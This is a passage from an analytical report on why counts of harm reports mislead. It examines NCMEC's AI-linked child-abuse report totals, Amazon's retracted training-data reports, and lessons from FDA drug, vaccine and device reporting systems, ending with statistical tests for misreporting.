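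| Users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt to make some | 30,000 | 30,000 | As attempts |
| Users who used AI to "engage or alter" an abuse file, with no prompt | 145,000 | 145,000 | Partly |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats | 3,000 | 3,000 | No |
| AI link of unknown kind | 133,000 | 200,000 | Unknown |
| Stated total | 1,500,000 | 400,000 | |

The three rows that fit at least partly add up to 182,000. If every report in the unknown row also fit, the total would be about 382,000. So between 12% and 25% of the original 1.5 million supports the claim, and *F* is between 1.1 and 1.3 million. Even 182,000 is generous, because most of it comes from the "engage or alter" row, which may include people who uploaded an existing file to an AI tool without getting anything new out of it.

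Reports also don't each represent a separate incident. The AI company xAI filed more than 135,000 reports in 2025, and NCMEC at first found over 90% of them unusable because they lacked user information. The Senate Judiciary Committee says that xAI then resubmitted all its past reports, while Fernández (2026), an xAI executive, says that it resubmitted reports for 28,255 users. If both statements describe the same batch, xAI filed about five reports per user. The company had filed another 127,000 reports by late April 2026. Fernández does not say whether that number includes the resubmissions. If it does, part of the growth in the 2026 count will be repeated cases from 2025.

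### Amazon's million

Before Amazon reviewed its reports, one could defend the 1.5 million as a wider count of any suspected child exploitation with an AI connection, which would include abuse images found in training data. Pfefferkorn and Bloomberg both took Amazon's reports to be matches to known images of real victims, and The Star's reprint of the Bloomberg investigation had the same reading in its headline, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*.

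It was also mostly wrong. In April 2026, Amazon (2026) told Senate Judiciary Committee chair Charles Grassley that its staff had reviewed all 1,098,047 reports from the training-data scans. They confirmed 4,376 as abuse material and judged the other 1,093,671 (99.6%) to be false positives, which Amazon withdrew. The withdrawn reports count as false entries on both the narrow claim and the wide one.

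The revised total of "more than 400,000" is roughly what remains after the withdrawal. The unknown row grew because the first breakdown fell about 70,000 short of its total, and NCMEC seems to have put the unexplained remainder there. But NCMEC's annual CyberTipline report still gives 1.5 million, so there are two official totals for the same year.

The revision also did not extend to 2024. Amazon set up its separate reporting channel for AI data that year, and Pfefferkorn notes that the channel filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If those reports carried the AI label, as the 2025 ones did, they make up nearly half of the 67,000 that NCMEC still gives for the year. The growth from 2024 to 2025 then depends on how much of Amazon's contribution a user removes:

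- With Amazon in both years, the count grew about 22-fold.
- With the revised 2025 total and the original 2024 one, it grew about 6-fold.
- With Amazon's AI channel taken out of both years, it grew about 11-fold.

A reader of NCMEC's current page would calculate the middle figure, which is the least consistent of the three because it removes the false entries from only one year.

Starting the comparison in 2023 makes the problem worse. NCMEC's form only gained an option to flag files as AI-generated in October of that year, so the 4,700 comes mostly from months when companies had no such option. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) reports that Childlight, a child-safety research institute, used that figure as the base for a rise of more than 8,400%. Childlight also warned that reporting practices can make the figures look like a surge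 in AI-generated material.

### The files nobody flagged

The count of reports was far too high, but companies flagged far too few AI-generated files. They flagged about 11,000 from 2023 to 2025, equal to about 7% of the 158,000 that NCMEC's staff identified. The true recording rate is lower still, because staff will not recognise every AI image and many files never reach the hotline. In 2025, just over 300 of the more than 2,000 companies registered to send reports submitted any.

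Some of the gap has innocent explanations. The flag is optional and did not exist for most of 2023, and a company that finds files by automatic matching may never look at them. An AI company might prefer not to record that its own product made an image, but nobody has produced evidence that this happened.

The 147,000 or so files that companies failed to flag do not offset the over-reporting, because the over-reporting is measured in reports, not files. Amazon's reports came without the files, which would explain how a million of them could raise the count of reports while barely changing the count of flagged files.

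AI-generated abuse material has grown, though probably by much less than the hotline's raw figures imply. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, assess the imagery themselves. They recorded 193 reports of realistic AI-generated material in 2024 and 491 in 2025, a rise of 154%, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. That count doesn't measure the true growth either, because it has its own recording rate and covers only what one organisation found.

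### How the half-year figure travelled

NCMEC began with careful wording. In March 2025 its president told the Senate that reports with a generative AI "nexus" had risen 1,325%, and said this covered several things, including sexual chats with a bot that pretends to be a child (DeLaune, 2025). In July, *The New York Times* put the number of AI-related reports in the first half of the year at 485,000. The Star's reprint, *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), opens with a "new flood" of material created by AI. Engadget's *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet* (2025) then described all 485,000 as reports of AI-generated material.

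The *Times* corrected its article a day after publication. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* quotes the correction, which said that the number covered attempts to make material with AI as well as the material itself. The correction was still wrong about most of the reports, which came from Amazon scans that involved neither.

On July 22, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced their bill on training data. A press release from Cornyn's office, *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), said that AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate", with nearly half a million "incidents" reported in six months. In less than two weeks, the description of the figure had changed from reports to incidents, and from material linked to AI to material generated by it. The release came out after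 the correction but did not reflect it.

In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) gave the half-year total as 440,419, up from 6,835 in the first half of 2024. It did not explain the difference from the 485,000 in the *Times*, or mention Amazon. A senior vice president said the statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm". Others soon repeated the comparison. *NCMEC's 2025 Report* (2025), from the campaign group Fight the New Drug, said that AI exploitation was up 6,000%. A congressman's statement on Capitol Releases used the same two numbers to argue that the industry has an obligation to help pay for AI's social costs.

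Grassley (2026) was still using the 440,419 figure after Bloomberg's investigation in January 2026. On March 2, he wrote to NCMEC that AI-related cases were "skyrocketing" and gave the figure as an example. His letter cites the Bloomberg story in a footnote, as evidence about abuse images in training data. Five weeks later, his committee published the breakdown that separated out Amazon's reports.

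### The correction overshot

Some corrections to the story went too far the other way. Bloomberg paraphrased Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, as saying that apart from Amazon's, the AI-related reports of 2025 came in "really, really small volumes". Pfefferkorn concluded from this that there were very few reports of AI-generated material and that there had never been a massive increase. Techdirt repeated the claim.

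But the *Times* had already reported that OpenAI alone filed 75,000 AI-related reports in half a year, and NCMEC's March breakdown left around 400,000 reports for 2025 that were not Amazon's. McNulty may have meant only reports from training data, although the 12,000 that other companies filed is not tiny either. Removing a large *F* shows that the old total was wrong, but not that *sN* is small. Here *sN* turned out to be larger than the previous year's entire count.

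### Who moved the count, and why

Amazon's over-reporting still looks defensive after the retraction, and the penalties for not reporting help explain why. A US company that knowingly fails to report abuse material risks a fine, and the REPORT Act raised the maximum. Companies are not legally required to include any particular information in a report, so filing every doubtful match with no detail was safer and easier than checking a million files by hand. Companies had also seen that low numbers attract attention. In April 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn demanded that Google, Microsoft, Discord and X explain a fall in their reports, which *Blackburn Launches Inquiry with Tech Companies on Efforts to Protect Kids Online* (2025), from her office, called "puzzling and alarming".

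The lack of detail in Amazon's reports is harder to excuse. NCMEC told the committee that an Amazon representative had said the company's systems were "intentionally designed" not to keep information about the content or the user. Amazon had maintained that it lacked the data for actionable reports, yet by April 2026 it had supplied web addresses, where available, for the confirmed files. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), Amazon now has people check each match from the public web before filing, and includes the source address and the file. It could apparently have done much of this earlier, which suggests that it wanted to limit its own workload and liability. None of this suggests that it planned to raise a national total.

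Amazon's incentives have also reversed since then, because a million abuse files in its training data would be a much bigger scandal than 4,376. The reviewers who cleared the rest worked for Amazon, and NCMEC had not received the files in the original reports. If the reviewers were wrong about only 1% of the files they cleared, they would have missed nearly 11,000 abuse files, and the true number would be about three and a half times what Amazon confirmed. That is no reason to assume they were wrong, but an outside check of a random sample would be worthwhile.

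NCMEC's conduct is harder to explain than Amazon's. It had no files from Amazon to examine, so in September 2025 it had little basis for describing the combined total as children suffering harm. Its staff cited the same figure to the Senate that December. But it has since gone further than its breakdown by cutting the headline number on its AI page by more than a million, which an organisation trying to inflate the problem would hardly do. Carelessness with an alarming number seems more likely than deceit.

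Much of the distortion came from a single checkbox, "Generative AI", which companies used for AI-made images, for text prompts asking for them, for old abuse images that users uploaded with a prompt, and for matches in training data. The hotline's technical documentation defines the label as a file believed to be AI-generated, and under that definition Amazon should not have ticked the box. Companies can explain their reports in a free-text field, but Amazon evidently did not do so in its mass filings. A separate box for training data would have put nearly 80% of the half-year figure in a different category before any journalist saw it. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was in the early stages of a multi-year overhaul of the system. In June 2026, three years into the series, Ossoff (2026), a US senator investigating AI's harm to children, was still asking NCMEC to define "generative AI nexus".

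## Using what drug, vaccine and device reports have taught

Medical regulators were working with flawed counts long before anyone counted AI incidents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reports of suspected drug harm going back to 1969. By March 2022 it held more than 24 million of them, according to De's *Reporting and Public Viewing of Individual Case Safety Reports (ICSRs)*. Companies, doctors, patients and lawyers send these reports, and each has reasons to file some and not others. Researchers can sometimes check the reports against medical records, so they have measured errors that users of AI counts mostly have to guess at.

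### How the three systems work

An adverse event is any medical problem that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. If the product did cause it, the problem is an adverse reaction. Reporting systems collect adverse events, and officials then try to work out which are reactions.

| | Drugs | Vaccines | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) | Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) | Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) |
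| Who must report | Companies that hold the drug's approval or appear on its label | Vaccine makers and healthcare providers, for certain events | Manufacturers, importers, and facilities such as hospitals and nursing homes |
| Who may report | Health professionals, patients and others | Anyone | Health professionals, patients and others |

The federal rule for drugs, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, requires a company to review information from any source, including unpublished papers. If an event is both serious and unexpected, the company has 15 calendar days to report it. It reports other events in batches, every quarter for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to report. Under the rule, filing a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, which removes one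 reason not to report.

These deadlines can distort counts by submission date. An "unexpected" event is one that the drug's label does not list, so once the label lists a side effect, companies can hold new cases for the next batch. The count could then dip after the warning is added and jump when the batch arrives, even if patients suffered the side effect just as often throughout.

For devices, FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives manufacturers 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, or five working days if the problem needs urgent action. A hospital must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer. It must report a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown, and it need not report malfunctions. The FDA therefore often depends on a device's manufacturer to pass on reports of injuries the device caused.

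A device maker's duty is stricter than a carmaker's under the crash order. According to FDA's *Summary of MDR Reporting Requirements*, it must supply everything "reasonably known" to it, including anything it could find out by contacting the hospital. FDA staff can also inspect its files.

Nobody verifies a report before it enters these systems. VAERS accepts every report without judging whether the vaccine was responsible. It once accepted a report that a flu vaccine had turned a man into a huge green monster. The entry was removed only because Laidler, who filed it, agreed, according to the medical blog Respectful Insolence (2008).

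Reviewers check reports later, and only some of them. In FDA's *Understanding CDER’s Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data*, Gerald Dal Pan, who directs the agency's drug surveillance office, explains that reviewers remove duplicates, apply a standard definition of the illness and assess whether the drug caused it. They do this by reading the written account of each case, which the public cannot see. Dal Pan says a new safety concern depends on evidence of a causal link, not the number of reports.

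Members of the public who count the entries themselves therefore have less information than the FDA, and they can mistake a change in what is published for a change in harm. Until May 8, 2025, the public VAERS files included only the first report for each combination of patient, vaccine and dose. They now also include later reports about the same event, so the files grew without any additional events.

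The systems are also merging. On March 11, 2026, the FDA replaced FAERS with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which also displays VAERS data. The FDA planned to move device reports there by the end of May, but *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (July 2026) still used MAUDE.

### Most reactions go unreported

The best-known estimate of under-reporting comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006). It reviews 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached an official reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%.

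These estimates don't give a reliable multiplier for raw report counts. If doctors report 6% of reactions, each report represents about 17, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98% unreported, which gives multipliers of about 6 to 50. The studies also counted confirmed or suspected reactions, whereas a database of adverse events includes events that happened by coincidence. Multiplying a raw total by 17 multiplies those events too.

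Severity makes some difference to reporting. In five of the ten studies of general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions but 80% for serious ones. In hospitals, the median was still 95% for serious reactions. In studies of a particular drug and a particular serious reaction, it was somewhat lower, at 85%.

When people report serious harm more often than minor harm, a list of reports makes harm look more serious than it is. Suppose a drug causes 1,000 reactions, 100 of them serious, and doctors report 20% of the serious ones and 3% of the others. The list would contain 20 serious reactions and 27 minor ones, so 43% of its entries would be serious, compared with 10% of all reactions.

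In *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020), Miller, McNeil and colleagues measured the recording rate for anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis). They divided the rate of VAERS reports per dose by the rate in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccinations to the health records of several large care providers. The table combines some of their results with three earlier estimates they cite.

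| Event | Vaccine | Share reaching VAERS |
|---|---|---|
| Rash | Measles, mumps and rubella | Under 1% |
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | Seasonal flu, 2012–13 | 12% |
| Anaphylaxis | Seasonal flu | 13% |
| Anaphylaxis | Measles, mumps and rubella | 25% |
| Intussusception, a bowel obstruction | Rotavirus | 47% |
| Paralytic polio | Oral polio | 68% |
| Anaphylaxis | H1N1 pandemic flu, 2009 | 76% |

Several of these percentages are based on few cases. For Guillain-Barré syndrome after the H1N1 vaccine, VAERS had 86 reports from 64.6 million doses, or 1.33 per million. The Datalink had nine cases from about 1.5 million doses, or 6.08 per million. Dividing the VAERS rate by the Datalink rate gives a recording rate of 22%. For the same syndrome after a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), Miller and colleagues calculated 64%, but the Datalink rate came from a single case, so chance alone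 could move that estimate anywhere from about 12% to well over 100%.

The recording rate also depends on who is reporting. Among men aged 17 to 44 who received the H1N1 vaccine, VAERS had 3.35 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome per million in the US military and 0.93 per million among civilians. Miller and colleagues suggest that the military's reporting policy may explain the gap. The military figure comes from only five cases, so the true gap could be smaller. Still, VAERS has no single recording rate, and applying one to every vaccine would make some look much more dangerous than others for no medical reason.

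Many drug reports are voluntary, and requiring people to report doesn't guarantee that they will. An earlier review by the team behind *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) found that health professionals' knowledge and beliefs about reporting strongly influence whether they do it, so harms can go unreported even when no one is trying to hide them.

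### Early peaks

In 1984 a researcher named Weber described how reports about anti-inflammatory drugs climb after a drug's launch, peak within a year or two and then decline. If this "Weber effect" were general, a new drug would look more dangerous than an old one simply because doctors were paying more attention to it.

This pattern does not seem to be general. Hoffman and colleagues (2014) found it often absent in FDA reports on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010. Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues (2015), in *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*, studied five drugs sold by their employer, Chugai. Reports on three of them peaked within six months of launch. Japanese rules require company representatives to visit hospitals regularly during those months and ask about side effects, which would bring the peak forward. These rules cover most new drugs, so Matsuda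 and colleagues had no comparison group to test this.

Their other results show that various ordinary events can raise the number of reports. More than a year after eldecalcitol's launch, regulators lifted a two-week limit on prescriptions, doctors prescribed much more of it, and reports rose. Four months after sevelamer's launch, its label gained a warning about intestinal perforation, and this may also have prompted reports. For all five drugs, serious reactions made up a larger share of reports after the first six months. Matsuda and colleagues infer that doctors stopped bothering to report minor reactions, though a change in the kind of patient taking the drugs could have the same effect.

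Harm that takes years to appear can't produce an early peak in reports. Pentosan polysulfate, a treatment for a painful bladder condition, came onto the US market in 1996. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Post-marketing safety of pentosan polysulfate sodium*, counted FAERS cases from 2004 onwards. They found 18 in 2004 and fewer than 75 a year until 2015. The count reached 1,026 in both 2022 and 2023, more than 25 years after approval. In the 297 cases with usable dates, the median time from starting the drug to the problem was 1,715 days, or nearly five years.

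### Publicity and appeals for reports

De's presentation lists media attention among the factors that affect drug reporting, and few specialists would disagree. It is harder to say how much publicity adds to the number of reports, because publicity often coincides with a real increase in use or harm.

The 2009 flu pandemic came close to testing whether stimulated reporting can bring in real cases. Health officials printed information about VAERS on vaccination cards, and every state appointed a coordinator to encourage reporting. VAERS captured 76% of anaphylaxis cases after the pandemic vaccine, compared with 13% to 27% for the other six vaccines that Miller and colleagues studied. The higher rate is consistent with the appeals bringing in more real cases.

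But the campaign also targeted Guillain-Barré syndrome, with help from the American Academy of Neurology, and the gain there was much smaller. VAERS captured 22% of cases after the pandemic vaccine (15% among civilian men aged 17 to 44), compared with 12% after an ordinary seasonal vaccine three years later. The same publicity for the same vaccine can therefore raise the recording rate much more for one condition than for another.

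A rise in reports can also be wrongly attributed to publicity. *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use* (Baroukhian, Seiffert-Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines hydroxychloroquine, a drug for malaria, lupus and arthritis that became famous in 2020 as a supposed treatment for COVID-19. Pharmacies filled about 483,000 more prescriptions than usual over ten weeks early that year. FAERS had no reports linking the drug to pemphigus, a rare blistering disease, from 2003 to 2015, but had 604 in 2022.

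Baroukhian and colleagues conclude that hydroxychloroquine probably triggers pemphigus. Neither that explanation nor publicity fits the details well. Reports peaked two years after the surge in prescriptions. Only four concerned men, while 1,366 concerned women, although people of both sexes caught COVID-19. More than half gave no age. Repeated copies of a few cases could produce this pattern, and De warns that duplicates are common in FAERS. Someone with access to the written accounts could check whether the 604 reports describe 604 different patients.

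### Reports filed by lawyers

Lawyers have an interest in adverse-event reports, since a long list of similar injuries helps a case. In 2006 Goodman and Nordin, in *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source*, set out to show how litigation had influenced the trends in VAERS. They searched the public files for words that indicated a lawsuit and looked at the most common symptoms in those reports. At the time, critics of vaccines were citing a rise in VAERS reports of autism, and the question was how much of that rise came from people who were suing.

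A word search takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it probably misses some cases, because a parent who files a report on a lawyer's advice might not mention the lawyer.

FAERS makes the check easier because it records what kind of person filed each report. For pentosan, Wang and colleagues found that lawyers had filed 2,286 of 4,643 cases, or 49%. Consumers had filed 30%, and health professionals of all kinds about 20%. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,614 reports on antidepressants in patients aged 6 to 18. Health professionals filed 52% of those reports, and only 26% came from the US, compared with 97% of the pentosan cases.

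The pentosan study also shows how easily a total can be overstated. Its abstract gives 11,471 "reports", but its table of cases adds up to 4,643. The larger number seems to be a count of symptoms mentioned in the reports, because the 428 mentions of one eye condition are 3.73% of 11,471. A patient with three symptoms would then be counted three times.

Half the cases came from lawyers, but the harm appears to be real. Case series and observational studies have linked long-term use of the drug to its best-known danger, retinal damage that can threaten sight. Many of the lawyers' clients may well have had this injury and might never have reported it without a lawyer. A lawsuit, like publicity, can therefore raise both the recording rate and the number of false entries.

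Litigation does distort the trend. Reported cases tripled between 2021 and 2022, but that doesn't mean the drug became three times as dangerous in a year. Wang and colleagues list reporters and years separately, so their figures don't prove that lawyers caused the jump, although the timing and the lawyers' share of reports make it likely. Recounting each year's cases without the lawyers' reports would settle most of the question.

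The new FDA platform may make it easier for lawsuits to raise report counts and for those counts to support lawsuits. It publishes reports in close to real time and draws its own charts. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) predicts that advocacy groups and plaintiffs' lawyers will run their own analyses, and Reed Smith, another law firm, notes that the dashboard gives plaintiffs' experts a new tool. A plaintiffs' firm could report its clients' cases to the FDA and then cite the rising chart in court, though the chart would show only how many reports had arrived. Morgan Lewis and Reed Smith both write for drug and device companies that face such lawsuits, so they have reason to stress this risk.

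### Reports the public could not see

The largest known case of missing device reports occurred within the rules. The FDA's alternative summary reporting programme let device manufacturers send some reports as summaries, which did not appear in the public MAUDE database. The agency closed the programme in 2019 and released millions of reports it had received since 1999, according to Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events*.

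The FDA had the reports all along, but the public could not see them. A surgeon who looked up a device in 2015 might have found a handful of problems and chosen it over a rival whose maker filed each case individually, with no way to tell from the database that the two companies reported differently. Tesla's redacted crash narratives also withhold information from the public, but people can at least see that each crash happened.

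Anyone comparing device totals from before and after 2019 needs to check whether the series includes the released reports. Some manufacturers have also been able to report malfunctions in quarterly summaries since August 2018. If one summary covers 50 malfunctions, the number of entries can fall after a company joins the programme while its devices fail just as often.

### AI-enabled medical devices

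MAUDE is the one long-running official system that already collects reports about AI products used on patients. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined its reports on roughly 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market between 2010 and 2023. A few devices accounted for most of the reports. The paper concluded that the system is inadequate for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective.

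Such a total, like Tesla's share of driver-assistance crash reports, may mainly reflect how widely people use those products and how diligently their makers file reports. The many AI devices with no reports could be safe, little used, or made by companies that never hear about the devices' mistakes.

Some of them probably belong in the last group. Suppose software that screens chest scans marks a small tumour as normal, and the radiologist agrees. The patient learns of the cancer a year later. To file a report, somebody would have to recheck the old scan, find that the software had been used and suspect that it contributed to the missed diagnosis. If the software misses one tumour in ten and its maker has always said so, the hospital may not see the miss as a malfunction, and it has no duty to report malfunctions anyway. An absurd reading from a glucose meter is much easier to notice.

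Some of the reports that do exist may have nothing to do with AI. A scanner that contains AI can fail because of a cracked casing or a loose cable. The AI Incident Database's causal test would exclude such a failure, but a count of MAUDE reports about AI-enabled devices could include it. That count therefore doesn't measure harm caused by medical AI, and could overstate or understate it.

### What carries over to AI counts

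The FDA does not treat the number of reports as a measure of danger, and the same reasoning applies to AI. Yuan and colleagues write that spontaneous reports are useful for deciding which cases to investigate, but not for ranking drugs by safety. An AI incident database can also work well for choosing what to investigate. A few detailed accounts of a chatbot encouraging self-harm are reason enough to examine the chatbot, regardless of how many others went unrecorded, but they are no basis for saying that one company's chatbot is twice as dangerous as another's.

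The problem of coincidence also applies to AI harm reports, and people who count these harms discuss it less than they should. According to VAERS, American infants receive millions of vaccine doses at the age when sudden infant death syndrome is most common, so some babies will die shortly after a vaccination by chance. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, and some of them will harm themselves in the days after a conversation but would have done so without it. A case file needs evidence of what the chatbot said and how the person responded, because the order of events alone is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed.

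Two fields in drug reports would help readers interpret almost any count of AI incidents. Every FAERS report records the type of reporter, which is how Wang and colleagues identified reports from lawyers. Each report also has a case number that stays the same in every follow-up, so an update need not be counted as a new case. The AI Incident Database has close equivalents of both, but the OECD's monitor can still list a later lawsuit over the same event as a second incident.

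Figures from medicine, such as the 94% rate of unreported drug reactions, can't be used to estimate how many AI incidents go unreported. Even within medicine, the recording rate ranges from under 1% for a rash to 76% for anaphylaxis during a reporting campaign. The Weber effect is a still worse guide, because it is unreliable for drugs and assumes that a product stays the same for years. A chatbot can change within months under the same name, as the improvement in OpenAI's self-harm tests suggests.

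Drug researchers can also estimate exposure from doses distributed or prescriptions filled, while AI researchers mostly lack comparable data. These figures exist for almost every product, but they are imperfect, and Miller and colleagues note that vaccine makers generally treat doses distributed as proprietary. Mengesha and colleagues had to piece together their own estimate of exposure to chatbots.

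Medical reporting also has the advantage of standardised diagnoses. FAERS and VAERS use a shared medical dictionary, and specialists have agreed criteria for deciding whether a patient had anaphylaxis, so two reviewers of the same file usually reach the same answer. No comparable standard exists for "scheming" or "manipulation". Medical systems can also draw on reporters trained to recognise injuries, whereas most entries in AI databases start with a journalist. However, the pentosan cases show that trained reporters may still file only a fifth of the reports.

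The most valuable resource is a separate record of what happened. Miller and colleagues could measure the recording rate only because the Datalink had the health records of about nine million people, whether or not anyone had filed a report. The FDA's Sentinel system covers over 300 million. Among AI products, self-driving cars come closest to having such a record, because police and insurers keep their own records of crashes. The company that runs a chatbot usually has the only complete record of a private conversation with it.

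## Testing one dataset for signs of misreporting

Many people who judge a count of AI harms have only the list, with no second record to compare it with. Some kinds of misreporting leave traces in such a list. Too many reports may come from people with a stake in the total, reports may arrive in clumps, amounts may stop just short of a legal limit, or the numbers may vary less than chance allows. Researchers in medicine, economics and public health have developed tests for these traces. The tests find irregularities, but the user still has to work out what caused them.

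### Who filed the reports

If a list records who sent in each report, a user can split it by type of reporter and see whether a finding survives. Drug safety researchers do this with the reporting odds ratio. It measures whether a type of harm makes up more of the reports about one product than of the reports about all other products. The researcher sorts every report into one of four cells:

| | Reports of this harm | Reports of other harms only |
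|---|---|---|
| This product | *A* | *B* |
| All other products | *C* | *D* |

The ratio is (*A*/*B*) ÷ (*C*/*D*), which equals *AD*/*BC*. A ratio of 1 means the harm is as common in this product's reports as in reports on other products. To get a 95% confidence interval, the researcher takes the natural logarithm of the ratio, adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(1/*A* + 1/*B* + 1/*C* + 1/*D*), and converts both results back from logarithms. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, a study of slow-onset drug reactions, treats a ratio as significant if the lower end of that interval is above 1.

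Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about chatbots. Of the 100 about chatbot X, 30 describe self-harm, compared with 45 of the 900 about other chatbots. The reporting odds ratio is (30 × 855) ÷ (70 × 45), or 8.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 13.7. Suppose one law firm's clients sent in 24 of the 30. Without those 24 reports, the ratio is 1.6, with an interval from 0.7 to 3.9, so the remaining reports no longer show that chatbot X stands out.

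Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, analysed 20.7 million reports from FAERS, the FDA's drug database, and found a much larger drop. They studied bone death caused by a failed blood supply, excluding cases in the jaw. For tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug that is the subject of mass litigation over bone and kidney damage, the ratio was 157.9 in all reports but 6.33 in reports from health professionals. Lawyers filed 5,937 of the 7,027 tenofovir cases (84.5%), and health professionals filed 148.

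Deleting the reports that lawyers filed does not remove all the reports that lawyers prompted. Qi and colleagues' first scan linked 47 drugs to bone death. After they excluded every report with the lawyer code, 46 of those drugs still passed all their statistical criteria, but only 35 passed when they kept only health professionals' reports. A person who answers a law firm's advertisement may file as a consumer, or complain to the manufacturer, which then sends in a report with the reporter's occupation left blank. The number of reports with the lawyer code is therefore only a minimum for the number that lawyers prompted. For tenofovir, 942 cases came from neither lawyers nor health professionals, more than six times the number that health professionals filed.

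Qi and colleagues therefore used health professionals' reports as their main check. A drug passed if, in those reports alone, it still met all the criteria and kept at least half of its original ratio. Tenofovir kept 4% and so failed. The check discards about half the data. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Monitoring System* found that health professionals had filed 48.8% of FAERS reports by March 2026 and consumers 48%.

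It can also discard real harm, because patients notice things that doctors never hear about. The ratio of 6.33 isn't the true size of tenofovir's effect either, because HIV itself raises the risk of bone death, and some of those patients would have had it on any drug. In Japan's database, where lawyers file almost nothing, the ratio was 10.5, but it fell to 2.75 when Qi and colleagues compared only reports about people with HIV. A modest real link is still possible. The split shows only that the figure of 157.9 depends on who was reporting.

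Solicited reports also lower the ratios of products that nobody is suing over, because they add to *C*, the number of reports of the same harm from other products. Qi and colleagues checked 34 drugs with no plausible link to bone death. The drugs' median ratio should have been near 1 but was 0.16, as if they prevented it. The median rose to 0.38 after the researchers removed reports naming the litigated HIV drugs and a group of bone drugs known for jaw damage.

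FDA officials have seen the same effect across the whole database. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes how Monica Muñoz and Gerald Dal Pan used an algorithm to find reports associated with litigation. About 4% of the 209,198 statistical signals they examined appeared only after they removed those reports. For metoclopramide, a stomach drug, 65% of all reports were associated with litigation. Muñoz and Dal Pan warned that advocacy groups can influence signals in a similar way. If a campaign gathered thousands of reports of self-harm involving one chatbot, every rival chatbot would look safer on this measure.

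### When the reports arrived

A delay test needs two dates for each report, the date the company learned of the event and the date the report arrived. The user compares the delay between them by company, by severity and over time. For any day when unusually many reports arrived, the user also lists the dates of the events. If most happened in the previous few weeks, it was probably just a busy day. If they stretch back over months or years, as in Tesla's late filings, someone has cleared a backlog.

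US researchers ran this test on 4.4 million reports that device manufacturers sent to the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. The reporting deadline was 30 days.

| Time from notice to report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
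| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

Twice as many late reports came in after six months as between one and six months. This fits backlogs better than ordinary slowness, which would make most late reports only a little late. More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers and involved 13 devices, so a regulator could start with those three firms.

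The results give little support to the idea that companies mainly held back the worst news. About 7% of death reports were late, compared with 14% of malfunction reports, as one would expect if companies hurried with the serious cases. The comparison is incomplete because of the missing dates, and the researchers could not determine why manufacturers reported late.

The missing dates also affect the total number of late reports. BMJ Group announced that manufacturers had filed over 1.2 million reports past the deadline, but only about 600,000 had dates that showed this. The larger number is correct only if all 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates were late. The data support a late share between 14% and 29%. A user should also check which companies leave the dates out, since a firm that wanted to hide its delays could leave the field blank.

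Recent events look promptly reported because the slower reports about them have yet to arrive. On December 1, for example, every report received about a November 1 event has a lag of 30 days or less. A fair comparison of two periods counts only reports that arrived within the same time after the event, such as 90 days.

Delays also have ordinary causes. A rule may allow quarterly filing, a company may inherit old cases when it buys a competitor, or a lawsuit may reveal an old event. A batch of late reports is more suspicious if it is filed just after a vote or a contract that the reports could have affected, and more suspicious still if the company had filed similar cases on time.

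The gap between using a product and suffering the harm can help identify solicited reports. Qi and colleagues estimated a median gap of 1,244 to 1,438 days for the litigated HIV drugs, compared with 71 to 265 days for steroids, a well-established cause of bone death. They consider the long gap consistent with lawyers recruiting old cases. A long gap alone would be weak evidence, because some real harms, such as the eye damage linked to pentosan, take years to develop.

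### Bunching below a threshold

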